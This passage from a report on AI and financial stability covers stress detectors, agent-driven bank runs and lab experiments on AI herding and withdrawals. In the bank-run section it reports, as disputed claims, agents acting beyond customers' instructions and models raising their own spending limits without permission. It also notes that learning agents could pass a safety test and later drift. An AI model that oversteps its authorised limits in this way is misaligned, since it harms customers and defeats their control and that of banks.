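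A detector can recognise failures without warning of them in advance. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports an example from outside finance. In tests on a language model called Apertus, one detector caught all 26 failures in the model's output but raised the alarm early in only one case.

SPOT may still help estimate how bad a downturn could be. The researchers added it to a model of the worst 10 percent of economic growth outcomes, which already included a measure of financial vulnerabilities. This improved the model's fit to past data by more than 6 percent one quarter ahead and more than 10 percent one year ahead. Allowing SPOT to have a larger effect when vulnerabilities were high improved the fit by about two more percentage points, as one would expect if vulnerabilities amplify triggers.

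The number of triggers SPOT finds depends on which language model it uses. On the same sample of articles, GPT-4o-mini identified a trigger in 24.2 percent and the larger GPT-4o in 7.8 percent. The two models' indicators still rose and fell at similar times, with a correlation of 0.85. A supervisor could therefore trust a change in SPOT more than its absolute level.

GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023, so hindsight may have influenced its scores for articles about the earlier crises. The researchers instructed it to use only the information in each article. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that hiding identifying details from a model leaves subtler forms of recall intact, and that only testing on data from after the model's training cutoff removes the bias by construction. In *DatedGPT* (2026), giving one model access to later text raised the Sharpe ratio,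 a measure of return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65.

Kellner and colleagues checked for this by comparing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini, which has a later cutoff. The two models agreed on about 83 percent of articles both before and after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff. This is somewhat reassuring, but two models that label triggers as rarely as these do would agree on about 70 percent of articles by chance. SPOT also rose in spring 2026 during the war in the Middle East, well after the cutoff. This is better evidence, but it is a single episode.

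### Why rare events produce false alarms

Even a good warning model produces mostly false alarms when the event it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose stress occurs in 5 percent of months, and a model catches 80 percent of those months but also raises an alarm in 10 percent of calm ones. Over 1,000 months, 50 would be stressed and 950 calm. The model would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30 percent of its alarms would be right.

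The formula is

share of alarms that are right = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

where b is the share of months with stress, d is the share of stress months that the model catches, and f is the share of calm months in which it raises an alarm. The table keeps d at 80 percent.

| Months with stress | 10% false alarms in calm months | 5% | 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 67% right | 80% right | 95% right |
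| 5% | 30% right | 46% right | 81% right |
| 1% | 7% right | 14% right | 45% right |

A model whose alarms are right 30 percent of the time can still be useful. An alarm raises the probability of stress from 5 to 30 percent, which easily justifies a few phone calls to banks or a request for data. Restricting trading or making banks raise capital would be much harder to justify, since seven in ten such interventions would be unnecessary. Supervisors might also start to ignore the model after several false alarms in a row.

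It takes a long time to find out how good a model is. If 5 percent of months are stressful, a test of three and a half years would contain about two such months. A model that catches only half of all stressful months would still catch both a quarter of the time, assuming the two are independent. Two or three well-known successes therefore cannot establish that a model is reliable. Nobody can yet apply the formula to harm from AI agents, because even the frequency of such harm is unknown.

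### Would these models notice a failure caused by AI agents?

The best argument for these models is that stress tends to show in prices whatever its cause. If many funds' AI agents gradually moved into the same trades, the firms on the other side could near the limit of what they can take on. Trading costs might then rise and currency gaps widen for weeks before a crash, and the BIS network could detect this without any data on AI. The March 2023 forecast offers some support, because the network had no direct information about banks. But its inputs included bond yields, and US banks had lost money on bonds as interest rates rose, whereas an AI failure might leave no comparable trace in the network's inputs.

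For example, a supplier could update a foundation model on a Monday morning and cause thousands of customers' agents to misjudge a bank's safety and withdraw deposits within minutes. Sixty business days earlier, the faulty update would not have existed, so prices would have contained no sign of it. The Covid-19 miss suggests that the network performs poorly when the cause lies outside markets. The researchers also removed weekends and used only prices from 9:30 to 16:00 local time, which would exclude a run on a Saturday night.

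Averaging makes short events even harder to see. If the gap's daily variation rose to ten times its normal level for one day, the 20-day average would rise by only 45 percent, and only after the event. The policy brief suggests that the changing weights could help the model detect new kinds of risk. The weights can change how much each of the 125 inputs counts, but they cannot add a measure of what AI agents are doing. The network also learned how to set the weights from data that ended in 2020.

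SPOT has a better chance of picking up public warnings about AI, since a journalist can describe a danger before it affects any price. But its first step tells the language model to exclude articles that are strictly about technology, and to exclude an article when in doubt, so a report of a flaw in a popular AI agent might never reach the second step. The list of trigger sources also has no category for AI. The ECB could change the filter and add a category, but a new filter would require classifying the excluded articles again. More coverage of AI could then raise the indicator even if the danger had not changed.

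Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* reports that the ECB presents such tools as a complement to expert judgement and stress tests. For AI risks, their most plausible use is to show when markets are already strained. Catching a sudden failure within minutes would require monitoring the AI agents directly.

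## Customers' AI agents and faster bank runs

A bank run is a rush of withdrawals by customers who fear that their bank will fail, or that other people will get their money out first. In a speech in Milan on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that customers' AI agents could make runs "unfold in minutes", leaving banks and regulators too little time to respond. He cited no example of this happening.

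### What banks have observed

Major banks told the Federal Reserve that they had found AI agents "attempting to take actions in retail customer accounts", according to the speech extracts in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026). The banks could not verify that the agents were genuine, that the customers had consented, or that the actions matched the customers' instructions. Fed Governor Barr, who gave the speech, did not name the banks, and Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) notes that he did not say how many accounts were involved.

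*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an October Axios report based on unnamed sources, says that a customer had usually given the agent a username and password and asked it to do something. Most banks' terms forbid this because they require people to log in to their own accounts. An agent can therefore be "unauthorised" under the bank's terms while doing exactly what the customer wants. The headline of Charles's article blurs this distinction.

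Some of Mills's sources also said that agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. This evidence is weaker, because a bank that cannot see the instructions cannot tell whether an agent has departed from them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026), a financial technology newsletter, said the most alarming claims in the Axios report remained unverified.

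| Claim | Status | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents log in with passwords that customers gave them | Observed | Unnamed sources at several banks |
| Agents attempt actions that banks cannot match to a customer's instructions | Observed | Barr, citing major banks |
| Agents act against or beyond their instructions | Disputed | Unnamed sources; Morgan Stanley says it has seen no rogue agents |
| Agents drain a bank within minutes | Scenario | Forecasts by officials, politicians and economists |

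In the Federal Reserve's latest survey of its market contacts, 87 percent considered AI a salient risk to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). But the worries Reuters listed were cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, so the survey is poor evidence that many people in the markets expect bank runs by AI agents.

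### How agents could drain a bank

A bank puts most of its deposits into long-term loans and bonds, so it could not repay all its customers at once. It keeps some cash for withdrawals and normally needs little, because customers pay rent, buy cars and receive wages on different days.

An agent that manages someone's savings might monitor the interest rates other banks offer, news and rumours about the customer's bank, and the bank's share price. How it responds depends on its instructions. US Representative Bill Foster told Banking Dive in June 2026 that he worried about everyone having an agent with "standing orders" to withdraw their money at the first rumour of trouble. If a customer gives a vaguer instruction, such as to keep her savings safe, the agent has to decide what counts as danger, and agents built on the same foundation model may reach similar decisions.

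Suppose 1.5 million of a bank's customers use agents and each has $20,000 there, or $30 billion in total. Each agent has a 2 percent chance of moving its customer's money on any given day. If the agents decide independently, about $600 million leaves each day, almost always within about $10 million of that figure. The bank can plan for this, especially if similar sums arrive from other banks.

If all the agents respond to the same signal, which appears on one day in fifty, the average outflow is still $600 million a day. But $30 billion leaves on the day the signal appears, and nothing leaves on the other 49. A bank that had recorded only days without the signal would have no sign of the danger in its withdrawal data.

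The bank would pay the first withdrawals from its ready cash. It would then have to borrow or sell assets, and if interest rates had risen since it bought its bonds, they would sell for less than it had paid. Selling $10 billion of bonds at 90 cents on the dollar, for example, would produce a loss of $1 billion. News of the loss could push down the bank's share price, and both the news and the price are signals that could make more agents withdraw. (A fund can face a similar rush when investors redeem their shares.)

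Agents can also weaken a bank when nobody fears for its safety. Banks earn much of their profit from customers who accept low interest because moving their money is a nuisance. Suppose the bank pays 0.5 percent on the $30 billion while a money market fund, which holds safe short-term debt, pays 4 percent. Matching the fund would cost the bank

$30 billion × (4% − 0.5%) = $1.05 billion a year

The bank's income from old fixed-rate mortgages would not rise to cover this cost. If the bank refused to match the rate, it would lose deposits and have to either borrow at market rates or sell bonds at a loss. Either way, it would have less profit to absorb losses, and a later rumour about its health would be more believable. This decline in profit would probably take months, so supervisors would have much more time to act than in a run.

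### The speed of the run on Silicon Valley Bank

People using phones and laptops have already emptied a bank in about a day. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology start-ups, had about $175 billion of deposits at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US deposit insurer. It had put much of it into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a $1.8 billion loss and needed to raise capital.

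Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, according to the California regulator that closed it. This was 24 percent of the bank's year-end deposits, and it left the bank about $958 million short of cash by the close of business. According to the Federal Reserve's review, management expected customers to withdraw more than $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning. In contrast, Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion, about 9 percent of its deposits, over roughly ten days before it failed in September 2008, according to its regulator.

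The review blamed the speed on social media, online banking and a small, closely connected community of depositors. Those depositors still had to hear the news, decide what to do and log in. An agent with permission to move money could do all of this in seconds, which is why Foster said agents could have caused the same failure in seconds instead of hours. Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* (2025), an AI-written summary of a congressional hearing, reports that the MIT economist Simon Johnson made a similar forecast there. These estimates and Barr's "minutes" are not based on measurements. They describe how fast an agent can decide, but the bank still has to process the transfers.

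Silicon Valley Bank is also an imperfect guide to which depositors would run. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured, and most of its customers were companies and their investors. The agents that banks have reported were in retail accounts, where most balances are small enough to be fully insured. A run by agents would look most like the 2023 run if companies let agents manage their cash.

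### A bank with $100 billion of deposits

Consider a bank with $100 billion of deposits and $15 billion of ready cash. Customers whose agents may move money hold 30 percent of the deposits. A rumour appears, and agents responsible for 60 percent of that money withdraw all of it within half an hour. The outflow is

$100 billion × 0.30 × 0.60 = $18 billion

The bank is $3 billion short. If transfers hold steady at $600 million a minute, it runs out of cash after 25 minutes. An alarm set to go off when 1 percent of deposits had left would sound in less than two minutes, leaving managers about 23 minutes to find more money or stop the transfers.

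The result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows. The table shows the outflow for other combinations.

| Share of deposits that agents may move | 30% of that money leaves | 60% leaves | 90% leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $3 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion |
| 20% | $6 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion |
| 30% | $9 billion | $18 billion | $27 billion |
| 40% | $12 billion | $24 billion | $36 billion |

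The bank can pay in seven of the twelve cases. When agents may move 10 percent of deposits, it survives even if every agent withdraws, so agents alone could not make this bank fail while few customers used them. However, other customers may follow the agents. If agents may move 20 percent of deposits and withdraw 60 percent of that money, the bank still has $3 billion in cash. If other customers then hear about the withdrawals and try to take out 5 percent of their $80 billion, they will ask for $4 billion and the bank will run out of cash.

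Speed matters because a sound bank could probably cover the original $3 billion shortfall if it had a week. It could sell bonds or borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks against collateral. In half an hour, it could raise the money only if it had already arranged the collateral. Silicon Valley Bank had not prepared well enough to borrow what it needed, according to the Federal Reserve's review.

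Foster told Banking Dive that the Federal Reserve could not respond to such a run using a "three-month-old call report", the financial statement that US banks file each quarter. He wants banks of every size to show regulators in real time which assets they could pledge, so that the Federal Reserve could act even if a run started "at 2 a.m. on a Sunday". This might save the minutes that officials would otherwise spend working out how much they could lend, but it would not prevent a run.

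International liquidity rules assume far slower withdrawals. The liquidity coverage ratio sets how much ready cash large banks must hold, based on a 30-day crisis in which customers withdraw as little as 3 percent of stable, insured retail deposits and about 10 percent of less stable ones. On the $30 billion in the example, this would be $0.9 billion to $3 billion in a month, compared with $18 billion in half an hour.

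### How long the barriers might last

The experts in Crosman's article, published six weeks before Barr's speech, thought technical hurdles and depositors' inertia would stop Meta's Muse or another agent from moving all consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon. Even if they are right, a single bank could still be in danger, because the bank in the example runs out of cash after losing only 18 percent of its deposits.

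Technical hurdles currently limit customers' agents. Beliūnas reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and the broker Schwab had all restricted outside agents since mid-October. Mills reports that most banks have approved or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see an account without moving money. But the blocks are unreliable because banks struggle to tell an agent with a customer's password from the customer. They may also be temporary. Bank executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents, and Beliūnas reports that some of the banks blocking agents are helping to design official access for Meta's agents. Even a read-only agent could speed up a run by telling its user to withdraw immediately.

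AI agents can already spend money outside the banks. Charles reports that they have made more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A customer who wanted an agent to handle money would not have to wait for a bank's approval, though these transactions do not show that agents could drain a bank's deposits.

Customer inertia has long protected banks. Many people leave savings in accounts that pay almost nothing, and their wages and bills tie them to the bank. However, an AI agent could leave enough in the account for the bills and move the rest. The customer would need to act only once, to set up the agent. After that, inertia could hurt the bank, because a customer who never changes her settings would leave a careless withdrawal instruction in place for years. The protection banks get from inertia could weaken quickly if agents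 were allowed to move money by default.

Deposit insurance seems the most durable barrier because it rests on law rather than habits or technology. The FDIC covers up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank, for each category of account ownership. An agent that took this into account would have little reason to withdraw a $20,000 balance because of a rumour. It might even make runs less likely by splitting a large balance among several banks so that all of it was insured. But an agent told to leave at any sign of trouble could withdraw insured money anyway, and insurance does not stop customers from moving for a better rate. Companies' payroll accounts also often exceed the limit.

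Transfer limits could slow a run considerably. In the example, 60 percent of the 1.5 million customers with agents is 900,000 people. If the bank let each of them send no more than $5,000 a day, the most that could leave in a day would be

900,000 × $5,000 = $4.5 billion

The $18 billion would take four days to leave, giving the bank time to borrow. A bank can keep such a limit indefinitely, but higher limits attract customers, and companies need to make large payments. A low limit also gives agents a reason to start withdrawing early, because waiting is too risky for a customer who needs four days to get her money out. Suddenly lowering the limit during a run could confirm the rumour.

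### What a bank could measure now

A bank does not have to wait for a run to estimate its exposure. It could begin with four measurements:

- **Agent logins.** The bank could count the accounts that agents use and the money in them. Agents that pass for customers would make this an undercount.
- **Standing permissions.** The bank could add up the deposits that agents may move without asking the customer again. Read-only access would not count towards this total.
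- **Shared providers.** The bank could group these deposits by the company that supplies the agent and, where possible, by the underlying foundation model.
- **Sensitivity to interest rates.** The bank could compare how much money leaves accounts with and without agents when a competitor raises its rate.

The first three could produce an early warning. If agents from one provider can move $18 billion and the bank has $15 billion of ready cash, the ratio of the two is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means a single faulty update or misread headline could exhaust the bank's cash. The ratio would probably rise over months as customers adopted agents, which would give the bank time to hold more cash or arrange borrowing. The ratio would not predict when a run might start. It would also miss agents from different providers that react to the same news, so the bank should also track the total across providers.

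Comparing the interest-rate sensitivity of accounts with and without agents needs more care. Suppose a competitor offers one percentage point more, and over the next month 2 percent of the money leaves accounts without agents and 10 percent leaves accounts with them. The agents may not have caused the whole difference, since people who look for the best rates may be quicker to adopt agents. The bank could get a better estimate by following the same customers before and after they connected an agent. A rise in their sensitivity would be useful evidence about ordinary moves for yield, but it may be of little use for predicting behavior in a panic, when the agents' instructions could matter more than the gap in rates.

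Most banks cannot yet make these measurements well. Mills reports that many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, and one executive said their bank struggled to tell agents apart. Blocking agents could make the data worse if it drives customers to ones that are harder to detect. An official connection that required every agent to identify itself would make the first three counts fairly easy, but it would also remove one of the obstacles that now make a run unlikely.

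### Consent checks for specific actions

Barr's proposed safeguards include strict authentication, technical limits on what agents can do and "explicit consent verification for specific actions". Sharing a password provides none of these safeguards, because it lets the agent do everything the customer can. A shopper who wants an agent to buy one item could give it access to far more of her bank account than the purchase requires, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The bank may then see what the agent spent but not what the shopper approved.

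A consent check for specific actions could work like this:

1. The customer registers the agent with the bank, which issues the agent its own credentials.
2. The customer sets a narrow permission, such as paying the electricity company up to $200 a month until December.
3. When the agent requests a payment, the bank compares the recipient, amount and date with the permission.
4. The bank makes the payment if they match. If they do not, it asks the customer to confirm the payment in its app.

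A request to send $40,000 to a new account elsewhere would therefore wait for the customer's approval. The bank has to run this check on its own systems, because an agent may be able to change any limit it can access. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on wallets from the cryptocurrency company Circle without a person's permission.

Such checks would help most against fraud and mistakes. They would do less to prevent a run, because Barr's warning about speed applied even to legitimate agents, Reuters reported. A customer can validly authorize her agent to move all her savings if the bank's share price falls by 20 percent. If a million customers did the same, all their transfers would pass the checks.

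A bank could slow these withdrawals by requiring new confirmation for every large transfer, whatever the customer had agreed to earlier. If the withdrawals began at two in the morning, most customers would be asleep, and the bank would gain several hours. But the bank also profits from making it harder to leave for a better rate, so customers could reasonably suspect its motives. And if only one bank imposed a delay, it could look unable to pay. Supervisors could reduce this problem by setting the same confirmation rule for all banks before any was in trouble.

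Liability for losses will affect who builds the checks. Wells Fargo planned to treat an agent's actions as the customer's own from 24 November, according to Beliūnas, which would leave customers who share their passwords with less protection against fraud. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel that PYMNTS covered argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give providers a reason to record what each customer asked for, information that banks now lack.

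## Laboratory experiments on herding and withdrawals by AI investors

No bank has records of how customers' AI agents act in a panic, but in two papers published by central banks, researchers put AI systems in artificial financial situations and recorded their choices. A Federal Reserve paper examined whether AI traders follow the crowd, and an ECB paper examined whether AI investors pull their money out of a fund.

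### How information cascades start

In an information cascade, people ignore what they know themselves because other people's actions seem to outweigh it. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either 100 or 0, with equal chances. Each trader gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70 percent of the time. Traders act one after another, and each can see the earlier trades but not the signals behind them. If every trade so far has revealed a signal, then

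odds that the share is worth 100 = (0.7 ÷ 0.3)^(good signals − bad signals)

Two traders have bought, which suggests two good signals. The odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. A third trader then gets a bad signal. It cancels one of the good ones, so she puts the probability at 0.70 and values the share at 70.

Her decision depends on the price. If it is fixed at 50, half the top value, she buys despite her bad signal. The fourth trader learns nothing from her purchase, because she would have bought with either signal. He is therefore in the same position as she was and buys too. From then on, nobody's private information reaches the market, and the run of purchases rests on two signals that could both be wrong. If traders follow their own signals until one side is two trades ahead, about 16 percent of these cascades go in the wrong direction.

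If the price has risen to 84 after the first two purchases, the third trader sells, because she values the share at only 70. Her sale reveals her signal and brings the price back down. A price that fully reflects earlier trades therefore prevents cascades.

Cascades can return if the price reacts too little. Suppose the market maker, the dealer who sets the price, sees only a 15 percent chance that news has changed the share's value. If there is no news, people trade at random. Even when there is news, 5 percent of traders have no signal and also trade at random. The market maker therefore treats only about 14 percent of trades as informed, and each purchase multiplies its odds by 1.17. Two purchases raise the price from 50 to about 58.

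A trader who has received a signal knows that something happened, so for her each purchase multiplies the odds by 2.26. Even with a bad signal, she values the share at about 69 after two purchases, so she buys at 58. This situation, which economists call event uncertainty, makes herding profitable for the individual trader, although the herd can still be wrong.

### The Federal Reserve's herding experiment

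Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave this task to language models. They compared the results with those in a 2009 paper by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, who had run a version with 32 finance professionals in London. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with 32 simulated participants in four groups of eight. They ran the experiment separately on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

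In each of eight rounds, every participant chose whether to buy, sell or not trade for each of two possible signals, good and bad. A computer then picked one participant to trade, and the price moved in response. Collecting both choices lets the researchers see whether the signal affected the decision. A participant that would buy with either signal is herding if most earlier trades were purchases, and contrarian if most were sales.

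One version of the experiment had no event uncertainty, so following one's own signal was always the most profitable choice. In the other version, which had the 15 percent chance described above, herding was sometimes more profitable.

| Choice | People, event certain | AI, event certain | People, event uncertain | AI, event uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed both signals | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
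| Followed one signal, did not trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Herding | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Contrarian | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Same trade with either signal, no majority to follow | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Did not trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Traded against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The AI figures are averages across the four models. In a revised draft of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) used simulation to estimate the human figures for herding and contrarian trades.

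The AI participants never herded in either version, but people herded in only about 5 or 6 percent of their decisions, so the difference in herding is smaller than the headline result suggests. More of the gap came from people who did not trade at all.

The models included in these averages also differed widely. When the event was certain, Llama 3 followed both signals in 98 percent of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71 percent. Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 did so in only 38 and 37 percent, less often than the human participants. Each model made at most 256 decisions per version, spread over four short markets, so these percentages are based on few independent cases.

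### Why the models did not herd

Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", but it was not always the most profitable choice. With event uncertainty, herding would have been more profitable in 37 percent of the AI participants' decisions, and they did not herd in any of those cases.

The models' written explanations suggest why. In about 63 percent of them, the model valued the share using its own signal alone, at 70 (0.7 × 100) after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In one market with event uncertainty, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had not traded, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 received a bad signal, valued the share at 30 and chose to sell. Taking the earlier trades into account would have given a value of 83, so it should have bought.

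The same mistake explains the contrarian trades. In a market without event uncertainty, the price had fallen to 15.52, and an AI participant chose to buy despite a bad signal because it valued the share at 30. The price already reflected several sales, and combined with the bad signal, it implied a value of about 7.

Hansen and Lee also tried a version with the price fixed at 50, where cascades start most easily. The AI participants followed both signals in more than 99 percent of decisions, though herding would have paid better in 38 percent. So the models avoided herding mainly because they neglected what other traders knew, and a model without this mistake might herd more. The models' explanations are imperfect evidence, since a model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its choice. Hansen and Lee acknowledge this in the 2026 draft but find the explanations consistent with the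 choices.

### Telling the models when herding pays

A trading firm would probably try to make its AI more profitable, so Hansen and Lee tested agents with extra guidance. Whenever the theory favoured herding, they told the model in the prompt that it was optimal to "follow the herd" and whether to buy or sell.

With event uncertainty, the guided agents herded in 47 percent of decisions, and the share in which they followed both signals fell from 97 to 19 percent. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the experiment's play money. Herding was the best choice in 82 percent of their decisions, so they still missed many opportunities. Given the same guidance, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded 75 percent of the time and Nova Pro never did.

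General instructions to seek profit had much less effect than detailed guidance. The results barely changed when Hansen and Lee told the models to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profits. When they made each unit of play money worth a million pounds, the models herded in 0.4 percent of decisions. A real firm could not easily copy the detailed guidance, because nobody outside a laboratory knows exactly when herding is profitable. But it might unintentionally get a similar result if it trained an agent on past trades in which following the crowd had been profitable.

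The 2026 draft uses the measured choices to simulate 100 rounds of trading. Prices approached the share's true value faster with AI traders than with people. The median pricing error shrank fastest with guided agents and event uncertainty, but the average error never disappeared. After 100 rounds, three-quarters of these simulated markets had errors of 0.13 or less on the scale from 0 to 100, while the worst had an error of 99.99. In a few markets, early wrong signals started a cascade that never corrected itself. A supervisor who looked only at typical outcomes would conclude that these agents made the market safer.

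### A fund whose investors may withdraw

In *Ex Machina*, ECB Working Paper 3225, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave AI investors shares in a fund and had them decide whether to withdraw early. Economists call this a coordination game because each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can withdraw. Anyone who withdraws gets 1. The fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay them, so each payment uses up 1.25 of assets. An investor who stays gets

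payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where W is the number who withdraw and θ measures the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. Suppose θ is 0.6.

| Other investors who withdraw | Payoff from staying | Payoff from withdrawing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

An investor does better by staying in the fund if fewer than 20 others withdraw, and by withdrawing if more than 20 do. The two stable outcomes are that everyone stays, or that everyone withdraws because they expect the others to. The second is a run on a sound fund, and it leaves everyone worse off than the first.

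This conflict exists only when θ is between 0.5 and about 0.76. Below that range, investors should withdraw even if nobody else does, and above it they should stay even if all 29 others leave. The researchers used the game to compare language models with Q-learning, an older and simpler kind of AI.

### Q-learning investors

A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error. It starts without knowing the payoffs and keeps a running estimate, called a Q-value, of how much each action earns in each situation. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks one at random, to find out whether the other has become better. After each action it updates that action's estimate:

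new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest payoff

The learning rate α determines how much the latest payoff counts, and Anand and colleagues set it at 0.1. Each training run had 500,000 rounds, and the random choices became rarer over time.

When the fund's return was certain, the Q-learning investors all withdrew below a θ of about 0.56 and all stayed above it, in every training run. An investor who expects each of the others to withdraw with 50% probability would use the same cutoff. A supervisor could easily predict this behaviour, although some of the withdrawals were unnecessary.

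The researchers then added default risk. The fund now paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of a certain 2θ. The average return was the same, so investors who care only about averages should have behaved as before. The Q-learning investors instead withdrew at values of θ up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying pays more on average whatever the others do.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and an agent has correctly learned that staying earns 1.6 on average if nobody withdraws. A default pays nothing, so the agent's estimate falls to 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44. After five defaults in a row, the estimate is about 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1, and the agent starts to withdraw. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but training is long enough for such runs to occur. Once the agent withdraws, it can discover its mistake only through random choices, which are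 becoming rarer.

Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will also avoid a cold one. A default hurts every investor who stayed, so many agents can learn the same wrong lesson at once. Their withdrawals then reduce the payoff for those who remain.

The mistake can also take a long time to appear. When θ was 0.8, the agents first learned to stay but later drifted back to withdrawing, and a higher learning rate made this happen sooner. Agents that keep learning after a firm deploys them could therefore pass a safety test while they are still staying and start withdrawing later, which would be a case of behavioural drift. Smaller losses reduced the problem. When the fund repaid 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the same average return, the agents stopped withdrawing in cases where staying was always better.

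### Language-model investors

For the other kind of investor, Anand and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They made a separate request for each of the 30 investors, and every request contained the same description of the game and the same payoff formula. They then used another language model to classify the reasoning traces by what each investor expected the others to do.

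The language-model investors also withdrew when the fund was weak and stayed when it was strong, but they split in the middle range. At a θ of 0.55, those who expected the others to choose the best outcome for everyone stayed. The rest withdrew because they expected the others to play safe, thought both choices equally likely, or wanted to avoid the worst case.

The AI investors split even though they had identical instructions and used the setting that minimises randomness. Tiny numerical differences between requests apparently made their reasoning diverge. The investors understood the payoffs. In the version with default risk, the break-even number of withdrawals they calculated in their traces for a θ of 0.55 averaged 13.6, close to the correct 13.3. They disagreed about what the other investors would do, and the game gave them no basis for settling that.

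Default risk hardly affected the AI investors, because they compared average payoffs. They also became easier to predict when the researchers replaced the exact value of θ with a slightly different private estimate for each investor. At a θ of 0.55, all 30 now expected the others to withdraw if their estimates fell below some cutoff. Sixteen withdrew and 14 stayed because their estimates differed, not because they reasoned differently.

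| What investors know | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact θ, certain return | All switch at about 0.56 | Split in the middle range |
| Exact θ, default risk | Withdraw up to about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default risk |
| Private estimates of θ, certain return | Withdraw more than theory predicts when estimates are noisy | Close to what theory predicts |

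A fund manager who tested a single language-model investor could therefore be badly misled, because the test would show what that investor chose but not how many of 30 identical investors would choose the same.

### Less herding does not mean fewer runs

The two experiments test different things, although their results seem to conflict. In the Federal Reserve's market, other people's trades provide information. A trader who ignores them loses some profit but adds her own signal to the price, which helps everyone else. In the ECB's fund, other people's withdrawals directly reduce what is left for those who stay.

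The Q-learning investors saw only the state of the fund and their own payoffs, not one another's choices, so they were not herding. They still withdrew together from sound funds. A test for herding alone would have missed this danger.

Some of the contrast comes from the type of AI, since Hansen and Lee did not test Q-learning. The language models handled default risk well in the ECB's game, which is somewhat reassuring about customers' agents built on them. But their disagreement in the middle range would be a problem for a fund deciding how much cash to hold. Anand and colleagues argue that regulators should collect data on the types of AI that investors use and how firms train them. The FSB's indicators count models and suppliers, but a count of suppliers would not show whether an agent learns from its losses or reasons about averages.

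### Evidence from newer models

The language models in both experiments are now old. Hansen and Lee's 2026 draft still uses the four models from the original paper, the newest from February 2025. DeepSeek's R1-0528 came out in May 2025.

Newer models may behave differently, and it is hard to predict how. A model that made better use of earlier trades would make fewer contrarian mistakes, but it would also detect when herding is profitable. Better reasoning might not help language models coordinate in the fund game, because opposite expectations can both be reasonable.

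Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a task unrelated to finance. Each agent chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier experiment in which people downloaded songs.

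Seeing the counts moved most of the models much further from their independent choices than it moved people. On the researchers' measure, the average shift was about nine times the human one when the songs appeared in random order, and four times when the most popular came first. People's choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' choices did not do so consistently. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first.

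The song experiment is weaker evidence about markets than about a general tendency to herd. The people heard music while the models read lyrics, and nobody gained or lost money. The result still conflicts with the idea that language models are naturally reluctant to herd. The results may differ because Hansen and Lee gave their models a signal with a stated accuracy, which made it easy to calculate a value without considering anyone else. The song task gave the models no measure of how accurate their own opinions were, so the counts may have had more influence.

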